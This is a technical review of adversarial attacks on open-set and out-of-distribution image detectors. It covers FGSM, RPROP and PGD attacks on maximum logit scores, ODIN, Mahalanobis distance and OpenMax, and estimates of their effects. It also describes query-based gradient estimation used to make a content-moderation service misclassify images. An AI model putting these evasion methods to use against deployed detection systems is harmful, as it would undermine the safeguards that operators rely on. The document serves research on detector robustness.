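Dietterich and Guyer predicted the results of attacks on the maximum logit score (MLS), and Enevoldsen and colleagues ran the attacks. The Enevoldsen paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the proceedings of the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in January 2025. In uninformed attacks, which push every image's score the same way, false novelty lowered the AUROC more than false familiarity did. The reverse was true of informed attacks, which use the set labels.

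### The experiment

The images came from the TinyImageNet benchmark that Vaze and colleagues used, with 20 familiar classes and 180 novel ones. It has five versions, or splits, each with a different set of familiar classes.

The classifier was VGG32, a small convolutional network common in open-set research. Its accuracy on familiar images averaged 84.2% over the five splits. Before any attack, MLS had an AUROC of 0.83, which matches Vaze and colleagues' result for a well-trained classifier, so the attacks were tested against a strong baseline. But Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked only the first split. Another choice of 20 classes could give somewhat different figures, because novel classes are much harder to detect when they closely resemble the familiar ones.

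Every attacker had white-box access. Enevoldsen and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for single-step attacks and RPROP for iterative ones.

### How the RPROP attack works

RPROP stands for "resilient backpropagation". Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun created it in 1992 to train neural networks. An attacker can use the same procedure to change pixel values instead of network parameters.

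Like FGSM, RPROP uses only the sign of each gradient. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) moves every pixel value by the same amount α at each step, whereas RPROP keeps a separate step size Δ<sub>i</sub> for each value i. If the gradient has the same sign as at the previous step, the step size grows. If the sign has changed, the last step probably went too far, so the step size shrinks. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives the usual factors as 1.2 and 0.5:

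$$\Delta_i^{(n)} = \begin{cases} 1.2\,\Delta_i^{(n-1)} & \text{if the sign is unchanged} \\ 0.5\,\Delta_i^{(n-1)} & \text{if the sign has changed} \end{cases}$$

In the simplest version, the attacker then moves the pixel value by Δ<sub>i</sub> in the direction that raises or lowers the objective, keeping the total change within ε. The table shows how one pixel value changes in an attack that raises the objective, with a first step of 0.01 and an ε of 0.04.

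| Step | Sign of gradient | RPROP step | Total change with RPROP | Total change with BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | + | +0.0120 | 0.0220 | 0.02 |
| 3 | + | +0.0144 | 0.0364 | 0.03 |
| 4 | − | −0.0072 | 0.0292 | 0.02 |
| 5 | + | +0.0036 | 0.0328 | 0.03 |

RPROP moves farther than BIM while the gradient's sign stays the same, then takes smaller and smaller steps around the turning point, where BIM keeps jumping back and forth by 0.01. Sign changes are likely in a false novelty attack on the largest logit. If the largest logit alternates between fox and badger, the gradient for a pixel value that affects the two logits in opposite ways changes sign at each switch.

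RPROP is less suitable for training on small random batches of images, since the sign of a gradient component may change only because the batch has changed. An attack on a single image doesn't have this problem because the gradient is always computed for the same image.

Christian Igel, who co-wrote the attack paper, has long worked on RPROP. Igel and Hüsken (2003) proposed modified versions, and Florescu and Igel found in *Resilient Backpropagation (Rprop) for Batch-learning in TensorFlow* that RPROP with default settings trained recurrent networks better than two popular optimisers with tuned settings. That result concerns training, so it provides little evidence about whether RPROP finds stronger attacks than projected gradient descent.

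### The effect on the AUROC

The table gives the AUROC of MLS after each attack, compared with 0.83 before.

| Attacker | False familiarity (scores raised) | False novelty (scores lowered) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Order largely preserved | About 0.5 at an ε of 0.3 |
| Informed, FGSM | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Informed, RPROP | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The uninformed false familiarity attack raised the median MLS above the 99th percentile of the unaltered scores, so a typical attacked image looked more familiar than almost any image had before. But the scores of familiar and novel images rose together, which kept most images in the same order. Lowering every score brought the two groups' scores closer together, until the order was close to random.

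When the attacker raised only the novel images' familiarity scores, one FGSM step reversed the order of novel and familiar images. Lowering only the familiar images' scores also reversed the order, though a single step did so less thoroughly. When the attacker did both, the reversal was almost complete.

For false novelty with FGSM, using the 2-norm of the logits as the objective lowered the scores most, but an attacker seeking false familiarity has less reason to consider logits other than the largest. If the logits change linearly, an FGSM step on the top logit raises it as much as any change within ε can. Another objective can produce a higher MLS only where the logits change nonlinearly or where a different class's logit responds more strongly.

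### The same results at a fixed threshold

The AUROC doesn't give the number of wrong decisions at a threshold, but a simple model allows an estimate. Suppose the familiar and novel scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and an attack shifts a curve without changing its shape. The distance d between the centres, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.83 puts the familiar centre 1.35 standard deviations above the novel one. After the informed FGSM attack on novel images, the AUROC of 0.12 puts it 1.66 below, so the novel scores have risen by about 3.0 standard deviations. The FGSM attack on familiar images lowers their scores by about 1.9.

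The next table applies these shifts to two thresholds set before the attack. The lenient threshold accepts 95% of unaltered familiar images, and the middle one lies halfway between the two centres. All percentages are estimates from the model, not measurements.

| Attack | Error | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Novel images accepted | 62% | 25% |
| None | Familiar images flagged | 5% | 25% |
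| Raise novel images, FGSM | Novel images accepted | Over 99% | 99% |
| Raise novel images, RPROP | Novel images accepted | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Lower familiar images, FGSM | Familiar images flagged | 61% | 90% |
| Lower familiar images, RPROP | Familiar images flagged | 97% | Over 99% |

At the lenient threshold, the FGSM false novelty attack adds more errors than the false familiarity attack. The false novelty attack raises false alarms from 5% to 61% of familiar images. The system already misses 62% of novel images without an attack, so a false familiarity attack can add at most 38 percentage points. An operator who sets a low threshold to avoid false alarms therefore leaves fewer correctly detected novel images for a false familiarity attack to target.

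The estimates also apply to an uninformed attacker who uses the same method and ε, because each image's score moves just as far. A system could then accept nearly every novel image even with an AUROC near 0.83. The reported median also suggests a high acceptance rate, without assuming that scores follow bell curves. Both thresholds are far below the 99th percentile of the unaltered scores, so a system using either would accept more than half of all images after the uninformed false familiarity attack.

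The results for uninformed false novelty attacks are harder to interpret, because the median stayed above the 1st percentile and the percentile alone doesn't show how many false alarms occurred. If half the test images were familiar, the lenient threshold would reject about 22% of unaltered images in this model. An attack that moved the median below the 22nd percentile would therefore make the system flag more than half of all images.

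### How large were the changes?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.04 is about 10 brightness levels out of 255, 0.07 is about 18, and 0.3 is about 77. Ledda et al. and Khanmohammadi et al. used 8 levels, and Fort used 1. A change of 77 levels would probably be visible, so someone checking the photographs might notice the attack. This makes the uninformed false novelty result less worrying than its AUROC of 0.5 suggests.

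The scale of ε matters because many classifiers subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, often around 0.25. If ε limits the values after that step, the changes to the original pixels are smaller. An ε of 0.07 would be about 4 or 5 levels, and 0.3 about 19. The AUROC figures would stay the same, but the attacks would be much harder to see.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the ε used for FGSM and RPROP. According to the text, the iterative attacks used the same ε as FGSM or a smaller one, but a caption for informed false novelty gives 0.07 for RPROP and 0.04 for FGSM. If the caption is right, the fall in AUROC from 0.34 with FGSM to 0.06 with RPROP comes partly from allowing larger changes to the image.

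The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how much the difference in ε could matter. An ε of 0.07 is 1.75 times as large as 0.04. If the shift in the familiar scores grew in proportion, FGSM would lower them by 3.4 standard deviations instead of 1.9, and the AUROC would be about 0.08, close to the 0.06 that RPROP achieved. The extrapolation probably overstates FGSM's effect, because a single step becomes less accurate as it gets longer, so RPROP's extra steps may well have helped. Measuring how much they helped would require running both methods with the same ε.

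### Why the set label reverses the result

A formula from research on out-of-distribution detection offers one explanation. If a familiarity score S changes roughly linearly over a distance of ε, an FGSM step changes it by

$$S(x^{\text{adv}}) \approx S(x) \pm \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x S(x)\|_1$$

with a plus sign for an uphill step and a minus sign for a downhill one. The 1-norm on the right is the sum of the absolute gradients of all pixel values. Images with larger gradients therefore move further in either direction.

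Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used this formula to explain their detector, ODIN. ODIN takes a small step that raises the top class's probability for every image, much as an uninformed false familiarity attacker would, then scores the altered image. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than most outside images, even when a familiar image and an outside image had the same softmax score. The step therefore raised the scores of familiar images more, which widened the gap between them and outside images. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) gives a similar account of why ODIN works.

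If familiar images also have larger gradients for MLS, raising every score would push the scores of familiar and novel images further apart, and lowering every score would make them overlap. This would explain both uninformed results, but it is an inference, because Liang and colleagues measured the gradient of log-softmax, not of the largest logit.

The two gradients are closer than they may seem. ODIN divides the logits by a "temperature" T before it applies softmax, and T was 1,000 in the main gradient measurement. At such a high temperature the class probabilities are almost equal, so for K classes with m on top,

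$$\nabla \log p_m \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\nabla z_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \nabla z_c\right)$$

Apart from the constant 1/T, this is the gradient of the top logit minus the gradient of the average logit. If the attack barely changes the average logit, this difference behaves like the gradient of MLS.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the gradients used by a detector called GradNorm are generally larger for familiar data. This finding is less relevant here because those gradients measure sensitivity to the network's weights, whereas an attacker changes the pixels.

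#### Gradient size does not explain the informed results

FGSM does more damage by raising the scores of novel images (AUROC 0.12) than by lowering the scores of familiar ones (AUROC 0.34). This is the opposite of what should happen with an informed attacker if familiar images have larger gradients.

A second explanation doesn't depend on a difference in gradients. The runner-up logit limits how far MLS can fall, but there is no similar limit on how far it can rise. If the logits were exactly linear, an FGSM step to increase the largest logit would raise MLS by at least the amount in the formula, and a step to decrease it would lower MLS by at most that amount.

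Suppose a fox photograph has an MLS of 9 and a raccoon dog photograph has an MLS of 5. In a gradient-size model, each step moves the fox's score by 6 and the raccoon dog's by 4. In a runner-up model, each step moves either image's top logit by 6, but both images have a second logit fixed at 4. The table gives the fox's score minus the raccoon dog's after each attack.

| Attack | Gradient-size model | Runner-up model | Measured AUROC |
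|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Raise both | 6 | 4 | Order largely preserved |
| Lower both | 2 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Raise only the raccoon dog | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lower only the fox | −2 | −1 | 0.34 |

The runner-up model predicts the correct order of damage for all four attacks, while the gradient-size model puts the two informed attacks in the wrong order. The numbers are invented, and the uninformed AUROC of 0.5 comes from a much larger ε than the informed false novelty result, so the match is only qualitative. But the match shows that the reversal could occur even if familiar and novel images had gradients of the same size.

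The models also predict different results if the attacker keeps lowering every score. A difference in gradients would eventually push the scores of familiar images below those of novel ones, taking the AUROC below 0.5. If the runner-up logits stop both groups at a similar level, the AUROC should settle near 0.5. A very large ε could also bring the AUROC close to 0.5 by destroying so much of the image that the network can no longer distinguish a fox from a raccoon dog.

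#### Evidence for the two explanations

Enevoldsen and colleagues observed that downward attacks lower familiar scores more than novel ones, and that the size of an image's reaction to an attack correlates strongly with its MLS. Either of two explanations could account for both findings. An image with a high MLS may have larger gradients, or its MLS may have further to fall before another logit becomes the largest.

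Liang and colleagues provide some support for the runner-up explanation. They found that the top logit exceeds the average of the others by more in familiar images than in outside ones. They also give an exception, a familiar photograph of a dog whose "dog" logit was only slightly higher than its "cat" logit. An attacker who lowered only the "dog" logit could reduce the top logit only slightly before "cat" became the top logit.

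Their open-set test suggests that any difference in gradients may be small when familiar and novel classes come from the same collection. They trained networks on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and treated the remaining 20 as novel. ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.778 on one network and from 0.792 to 0.804 on another. These gains combine the effects of the high temperature and the upward step. On images that differed more from the training data, the gains were often above 0.1.

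ODIN's changes were also tiny. Liang and colleagues considered only values of ε up to 0.004 and found that a very large ε made detection worse, probably because the linear formula no longer held. If the pixel scales were the same, the uninformed false novelty attack used an ε 75 times as large as their maximum. The formula may describe the early effect of such an attack, but it is a poor guide to the final result.

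For the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the difference in sensitivity can be reversed. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the same perturbation shifts the MSP of outside images more than that of familiar ones. Their detector, PRO, therefore lowers every image's score, as an uninformed false novelty attacker does, before comparing it with the threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, this raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.872 to 0.882 on an ordinary network. ODIN, which raises scores, had an AUROC of 0.822 in the same test.

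The softmax function can explain the difference between MSP and MLS. If the top class has probability p and its logit changes slightly relative to the others, p changes by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.24 when p is 0.6. A familiar image at 0.99 would therefore need a logit gradient about 24 times as large as a novel image at 0.6 for its MSP to change as much. MLS uses the largest logit directly, which has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues similarly say that ODIN can fail because it raises the confidence of novel images that resemble familiar ones, while familiar images already have high confidence.

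Lowering every MSP may still be harmful, despite PRO's success. Chen and colleagues chose the size and number of steps to improve detection, whereas an attacker would choose them to damage it. PRO's benefit also shrank on networks with more classes, where familiar images became more sensitive.

They observed that many outside images ended up with a *higher* score after a large step in the direction that should lower it. This fits the runner-up explanation, because a step that overshoots can put a different class in the lead, as it did with badger in the three-pixel fox example.

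Gradient size may still contribute to the MLS results, but the evidence favours an explanation that includes the runner-up logits. A researcher could separate the two effects by recording the gradient size and the largest logit's lead over the second for each TinyImageNet image, then checking which better predicts how far the score falls.

### The verdict on Dietterich and Guyer's prediction

Dietterich and Guyer expected false familiarity to be "very easy" and wrote that false novelty "may" be possible. Their expectation about false familiarity holds up well. A single FGSM step on the novel images lowered the AUROC of MLS from 0.83 to 0.12, and the attacker didn't need any of the methods that take more computation.

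Fort's attack on a large vision transformer also altered only the novel images, and it reversed the order of the MSP scores with even smaller changes. The ease of informed false familiarity attacks is therefore not specific to MLS, VGG32 or TinyImageNet.

The second part was too cautious. False novelty was harder to achieve in one step, as expected when several logits must be lowered, but the iterative attack still reduced the AUROC to 0.06. The attack clearly works, even if RPROP had the advantage of a larger ε.

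As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the comparison between informed and uninformed attackers on another dataset or network. The finding that uninformed false novelty attacks do more damage than uninformed false familiarity attacks therefore rests on one split, one network and one score. The results for PRO and ODIN give reason to doubt that it would hold for MSP.

That uncertainty concerns the order of the scores, but Dietterich and Guyer wrote about missed alarms at a threshold. The set label makes no difference there, so their prediction about false familiarity also applies to uninformed attackers.

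## Attacks on other open-set and out-of-distribution detectors

Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked one score, the maximum logit score (MLS), on one network. Other researchers have attacked OpenMax, feature distances and several other detectors, but their experiments differ in which images they altered and in the goal of the attack, and both affect the result. For example, raising the MLS of every image barely changes the AUROC, but raising it only for novel images can reduce the AUROC to almost 0.

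### Attacks on the class decision

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, trained a ResNet-18 network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used OpenMax to reject the other four. They then attacked every test image, familiar and novel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowered the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.515 and the accuracy on familiar images from 93.1% to 31.8%, averaged over three choices of familiar classes.

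Two years later, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) extended the work and gave more detail about the attacks. FGSM used an ε of 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) took only five steps of 0.01, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.05, yet it lowered the AUROC further, to 0.456. Sehwag and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 1,000 steps, so a longer PGD attack might lower the AUROC even more.

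Both attacks raised the ordinary training loss and did not use the familiarity score. This loss requires a class label. For familiar images, the label was the true class. Novel images have no correct label, so the attacks used the class that the network predicted. The attacker therefore needed to know whether each image was familiar or novel, but this made little difference, because the network classified about 93% of familiar images correctly, and for those the true and predicted classes are the same. The attacks therefore pushed nearly every image, familiar or novel, away from the class the network had predicted.

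An FGSM step that raises the loss can make an image look more or less familiar, depending on the step's size. If m is the predicted class, the loss is −log p<sub>m</sub>, where p<sub>m</sub> is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so this step is identical to one that lowers log-MSP. A small step lowers the MSP, which is the opposite of what a false familiarity attack needs. A larger step can raise it by giving another class a higher probability than m originally had.

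Any effect on the novelty decision was therefore incidental. An AUROC near 0.5 is plausible when some scores rise and others fall in both groups, but it doesn't show that OpenMax would resist an informed attacker. Rozsa and colleagues had already found that altered noise and patterns could get past OpenMax.

### A network that removes adversarial noise

Shao and colleagues also proposed a defence, the Open-Set Defense Network. It builds on adversarial training, which alters images at each training step to fool the current network and then trains the network to classify them correctly. The 2020 version adds three parts.

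Denoising layers replace the feature at each position i in the image with a weighted average of the features at all positions j:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(m_i, m_j)\, m_j$$

Here m is the list of features before denoising, f gives more weight to features similar to m<sub>i</sub>, and N makes the weights add up to 1. The aim is to average out the noise the attack adds.

A decoder then learns to rebuild the unaltered image from the features of the altered one. A classifier only needs features that separate its own classes, such as foxes from badgers. Rebuilding the image takes a fuller description, which should also help distinguish a raccoon dog. The last part learns to recognise whether an image is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which encourages the network to represent the structure of objects. Training minimises the sum of the classification, rebuilding and rotation errors,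 and uses only familiar classes.

The 2022 version replaces the averaging with filters that learn which features and positions need the most cleaning. It also trains a second network on unaltered images, and each network learns to match the other's class probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of OpenMax with and without this version of the defence.

| Images (familiar classes) | No attack, no defence | FGSM, no defence | FGSM, defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, defence |
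|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers (6 of 10) | 0.913 | 0.564 | 0.794 | 0.541 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 (6 of 10) | 0.812 | 0.515 | 0.821 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| TinyImageNet (20 of 200) | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.768 | 0.486 | 0.599 |
| ImageNet (100 of 1,000) | 0.685 | 0.487 | 0.721 | 0.498 | 0.570 |

The 2020 version reached 0.791 under FGSM and 0.707 under PGD on CIFAR-10. Much of the protection comes from adversarial training, which on its own raised the AUROC from 0.460 to 0.661 in a separate PGD test on CIFAR-10. Adding all the other parts of the 2022 version raised it to 0.737.

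Some of the accuracies under FGSM attack look suspiciously high. On TinyImageNet, the defended network was 81.2% accurate on attacked familiar images, while the ordinary network was 56.8% accurate on unaltered ones. Shao and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to reduced overfitting. They say each familiar class had only 500 images, and adversarial training gave the network more variety.

Label leaking is another possible cause, because the attack uses each familiar image's true class to compute the change to it, in both training and testing. A transfer test on CIFAR-10 gives some reason to suspect this. FGSM images made on a different network, VGG-13, lowered the 2022 defence's AUROC to 0.749 and its accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 0.821 and 93.4% for those made on the defended network itself.

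An attacker with access to the defended network should be able to do at least as much damage as one without it. The white-box FGSM figures therefore probably overstate the protection. The 2020 version, for example, scored 0.791 under white-box FGSM but 0.736 in the transfer test. The PGD figures are a better guide, since the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred one. But Shao and colleagues left attacks designed specifically against the defence to future work, so even the PGD figures don't show how well it would work against an attacker who targets the novelty decision.

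### Attacks on the novelty score

Fort's attacks are closer to those on MLS because they follow the gradient of the detector's own score. All the AUROC results measure informed false familiarity. The only example of false novelty is a photograph of a crab. Its Mahalanobis distance rose from about 1,000, which is typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, which is typical of novel ones.

One crab can't show how often the attack works, but there is reason to expect false novelty to be easier against a distance-based detector than against MLS. Suppose a network has two features, measured in standard deviations, with class averages at (0, 0) for fox and (4, 0) for badger, and the detector scores novelty by the squared distance to the nearest average. A fox photograph at (0, 0) scores 0. If the attacker raises its second feature to 5, the squared distance becomes 25 to fox and 41 to badger, so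 a single change moves the image away from both classes. Against MLS, lowering the fox logit can leave the badger logit high, which keeps the MLS high.

The relative Mahalanobis distance reduces this weakness. It subtracts the squared distance to the overall average of the training images, MD<sub>0</sub>, from the squared distance to class k:

$$\text{RMD}_k = \text{MD}_k - \text{MD}_0$$

If the training set has equal numbers of foxes and badgers, the overall average is (2, 0). Suppose a novel image is at (2, 5). Its squared distance is 29 to either class and 25 to the overall average, so its relative distance is 29 − 25 = 4. An attacker who lowers the second feature to 1 reduces the ordinary distance from 29 to 5, but the relative distance is still 4 because both squared distances fall by 24. To make the image look familiar, the attacker has to change the first feature, which separates foxes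 from badgers.

In Fort's main test, which used CIFAR photographs for both sets, the AUROC of the relative distance fell from 0.971 to 0.718, while that of the ordinary distance fell to 0.413 at the same ε. The relative distance had a smaller advantage when the novel images were house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR photographs. Its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.432, and that of the ordinary distance fell from 0.994 to 0.345. A detector can therefore separate unaltered images almost perfectly and still fail under a very small attack.

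Averaging the scores of two networks also helped, even though the attacker followed the gradient of the average. The next table gives the AUROC before and after changes of at most 1/255. The second network combines a ResNet with a vision transformer.

| Score | Vision transformer | Second network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, before | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Ordinary distance, after | 0.561 | 0.549 | 0.687 |
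| Relative distance, before | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Relative distance, after | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.786 |

(The paper gives the last drop as 9.05 percentage points, but its figures differ by 19.05.) These networks took images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 384 by 384, so the attacker had about a third as many values to change. That may be why the ordinary distance held up better here than in the main test.

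All of these scores are post-hoc, meaning they can be added to a network after training. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) addresses what robustness to attack should mean for such detectors.

The same weakness appears outside image recognition. In *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested systems that identify how a radio signal carries its data, using eight familiar signal types and three novel ones. They altered only the novel signals and based each attack on the detector's own rule. AUROC fell below 0.5 for three of the four detectors. The fourth, OpenMax, started with a lower AUROC and lost less.

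### Attacks that aim for a particular class

Sehwag and colleagues required each attack to reach a chosen familiar class T. The starting images came from outside the training distribution or, for comparison, from the familiar classes. One of their two objectives, which the attacker minimises, was

$$\max\!\left(\max_{i \ne T} z_i - z_T,\; -\kappa\right)$$

If an image of a raccoon dog has logits of 3, 2 and 1 for fox, badger and deer, and the target is deer, this starts at 3 − 1 = 2. It becomes negative when deer has the highest logit and stops falling when deer's logit exceeds the next highest by κ. If κ is 5, a successful attack on a system with these three classes gives an MSP of at least 0.987, which is enough to pass most thresholds.

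However, the objective doesn't require a high logit. Logits of −4, −4 and 1 would satisfy it, but an MLS threshold of 5 would still reject the image.

Both novelty detectors in these experiments use probabilities. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the attack succeeded against ODIN 81.6% of the time, starting from photographs collected from the internet. The other detector trains the network to give roughly equal class probabilities to artificially generated outliers. The attack succeeded against it 47.1% of the time, starting from PASCAL VOC photographs. An attacker who would accept any familiar class should succeed more often.

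The starting image also affected how often attacks succeeded against networks with ordinary adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time when they started from familiar images and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise. Adversarial training on familiar images can therefore leave a network vulnerable to attacks that start from other kinds of images, although noise is a poor substitute for a photograph of a novel animal.

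### Adding the detector to the objective

A detector based on feature distances may catch an altered image even when the network's output looks normal. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether such a detector still works when the attacker knows about it.

The attack starts with a familiar image that the network classifies correctly and makes a large change, rather than the usual small one, while keeping the network's answer the same. In the main test on CIFAR-10, the change had an L<sub>2</sub> size (the square root of the summed squared changes) of about 12, equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values by about 0.22, or 55 brightness levels. Five people in a pilot study recognised only about 9% of images changed this much, but the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence.

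MSP and the energy score flagged none of these images. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, at a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered images. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance d to the classification loss, with a weight λ:

$$\text{loss}(x^{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\, d(x^{\text{adv}}) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l$$

Minimising the first term keeps the label, and minimising the second pulls the features back towards a class average. With λ at only 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave every image its original label, and the changes were just as large. The attack began to lose the label often only when λ was much larger, with 77% success at 0.05 and 11% at 1.

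Borji also fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on separate data. The attack used only the first detector's distance, but the second detector also flagged 0% of the images. An attacker may therefore need to know only that the system checks feature distances, not the exact averages it uses. Rozsa and colleagues expected something similar for OpenMax's stored class averages. The attacker still needs access to the network to compute gradients.

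The attack also evaded one alternative detector when Borji set its threshold on images that had not been used to fit it. The detector had seemed to resist the attack when Borji set the threshold on the same images used to fit it, but with that threshold it also flagged 77% of new unaltered images.

This experiment started only from images of familiar classes, so it doesn't measure false familiarity for novel classes. Its results are closer to those for fooling images. But the distance penalty doesn't depend on the starting image's class, and Fort's results show that attackers can also lower the Mahalanobis distance of novel images, with far smaller changes.

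### Attacks without access to the network

An attacker without the network's parameters can make altered images on a substitute network and try them on the target. In Shao and colleagues' tests, these transferred attacks were nearly as harmful to undefended networks as white-box ones. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.513 with FGSM and 0.528 with PGD. On SVHN, they lowered it from 0.913 to 0.528 with FGSM and 0.531 with PGD. The substitutes had a different architecture but the same training data, which a real attacker might not have. The attacks also targeted the class decision, so the tests didn't measure how well an informed attack on the familiarity score would transfer.

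The radio experiments provide a more direct test, because they transferred attacks on the novelty decision. The results varied widely. PGD attacks designed for CGDL, a detector that also checks how well it can rebuild a signal, reduced the share of novel signals that a detector called OpenGAN caught from 33.7% to 1.0%. But PGD attacks designed for OpenMax *increased* the share that CGDL caught from 33.3% to 65.3%. (These figures take the rows of the published transfer table as the detectors under attack. Yang and colleagues describe the rows the other way round, but that description doesn't fit the detection rates before the attack or their own conclusion that CGDL's attacks transfer best.)

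Borji's large changes transferred poorly between networks on realistic images. A second network kept the original label for only 23% to 50% of altered CIFAR-10 images, depending on which of the two networks the attack used, and for only about 10% of altered ImageNet photographs. Knowing what kind of detector a system uses is therefore of limited use to an attacker without a good copy of the network.

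If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate gradients from queries instead. Sehwag and colleagues used this approach to make the content-moderation service classify harmless images as objectionable. The attacker slightly raises some pixel values, then lowers them, and compares the two outputs. Doing this one value at a time for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 6,144 queries per step. Changing random groups of 96 values together takes only 64 queries but gives a rougher estimate.

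The moderation service did not classify inputs as novel or familiar, but the same method would apply to an open-set system that returns its familiarity score. A system that returns only a class name or "unknown" would give the attacker much less information.

### Which results can be compared

Informed false familiarity attacks also defeat detectors other than MLS, including MSP, feature distances and several detectors for radio signals, often with small changes. There is much less evidence about informed false novelty attacks, and Fort's crab is the only direct example in these studies. None of the studies tests both attacks under the same conditions, so we can't tell from them whether false familiarity is also the easier attack against other detectors.

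Comparing drops in AUROC would be misleading even where two studies use the same dataset. Fort shifts the scores of novel images in one direction and leaves those of familiar images unchanged, so a strong attack can bring the AUROC close to 0. Shao and colleagues alter both novel and familiar images without targeting the score, which is unlikely to reverse the ranking of the two groups so completely. A final AUROC of 0.5 in their experiment and 0.4 in Fort's therefore doesn't mean that the two detectors are about equally robust.

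| Study | Images altered | What the attack optimises | Main result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Familiar and novel | Error on the true or predicted class | OpenMax AUROC from 0.812 to 0.515 (FGSM) or 0.456 (PGD) | The attack doesn't target novelty, and the FGSM changes are very large |
| Fort | Novel only | The detector's own score | Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.980 to 0.413 | Changes are tiny but apply to enlarged images |
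| Sehwag and colleagues | Outside images, with familiar ones for comparison | One chosen familiar class | 81.6% success against ODIN | A success rate can't be converted to an AUROC, and any other familiar class counts as a failure |
| Borji | Familiar only, until unrecognisable | The original class and a short feature distance | Mahalanobis detection from 100% to 0% | There are no novel classes, and changes have a minimum size instead of a maximum |
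| Yang and colleagues | Novel signals only | Each detector's own rule | OpenMax detection from 23.3% to 1.3% (PGD) | Change sizes for radio signals don't correspond to pixel values, and the system missed most novel signals before the attack |

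## Whether an image's reaction to an attack reveals novelty

An attack changes the scores of some images more than others. A defender could therefore perturb every incoming image and use the change in its score to help decide whether it is novel. Images of a fox and a raccoon dog with the same familiarity score might still react differently to the perturbation.

### ODIN

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, takes one step that makes the top class more probable:

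$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\right]$$

Here p<sub>c</sub>(x;T) is the softmax probability of class c after ODIN divides the logits by the temperature T. ODIN compares the altered image's largest probability, computed at the same temperature, with a threshold. Altering the image requires no class label or set label. It helps when it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of novel ones, which Liang and colleagues attributed to larger gradients.

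The temperature solves a separate problem, which is that a familiar image can have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) when its top two logits are close. Suppose a photograph of a fox has logits of 8 for fox, 7 for badger and 1 for deer, and a photograph of a raccoon dog has logits of 8, 4 and 4 for the same classes. In both cases the top logit is 4 above the average of the other two, but the MSP is 0.73 for the fox and 0.96 for the raccoon dog. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have more uneven logits, perhaps because some familiar classes share features. At a temperature of 1,000, both images score 0.3342, so badger's high logit no longer makes the fox score lower than the raccoon dog.

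ODIN worked well on images from other collections. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it reduced the share of cropped TinyImageNet photographs accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%. In the open-set test on CIFAR-100, where ODIN barely raised the AUROC, it reduced acceptance of novel images only from 84.1% to 81.1%, also with a DenseNet.

In later open-set tests, Enevoldsen and colleagues report that ODIN did not improve on MSP, and they cite Dietterich and Guyer for the same finding. Tuning may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each outside collection using 1,000 of its images, which an operator can't do without knowing what the novel images will look like. However, they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

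### The adversarial reaction score

ODIN scores the altered image. Enevoldsen and colleagues instead tested the change in score, which they call the adversarial reaction score:

$$S_{\text{adv}}(x) = \max_c z_c(x^{\text{adv}}) - \max_c z_c(x)$$

If a downward attack lowers the maximum logit score (MLS) of a fox image from 9 to 4 and that of a raccoon dog image from 5 to 3, their reaction scores are −5 and −2. The MLS of familiar images usually falls further under such an attack, so a large drop suggests that an image is familiar.

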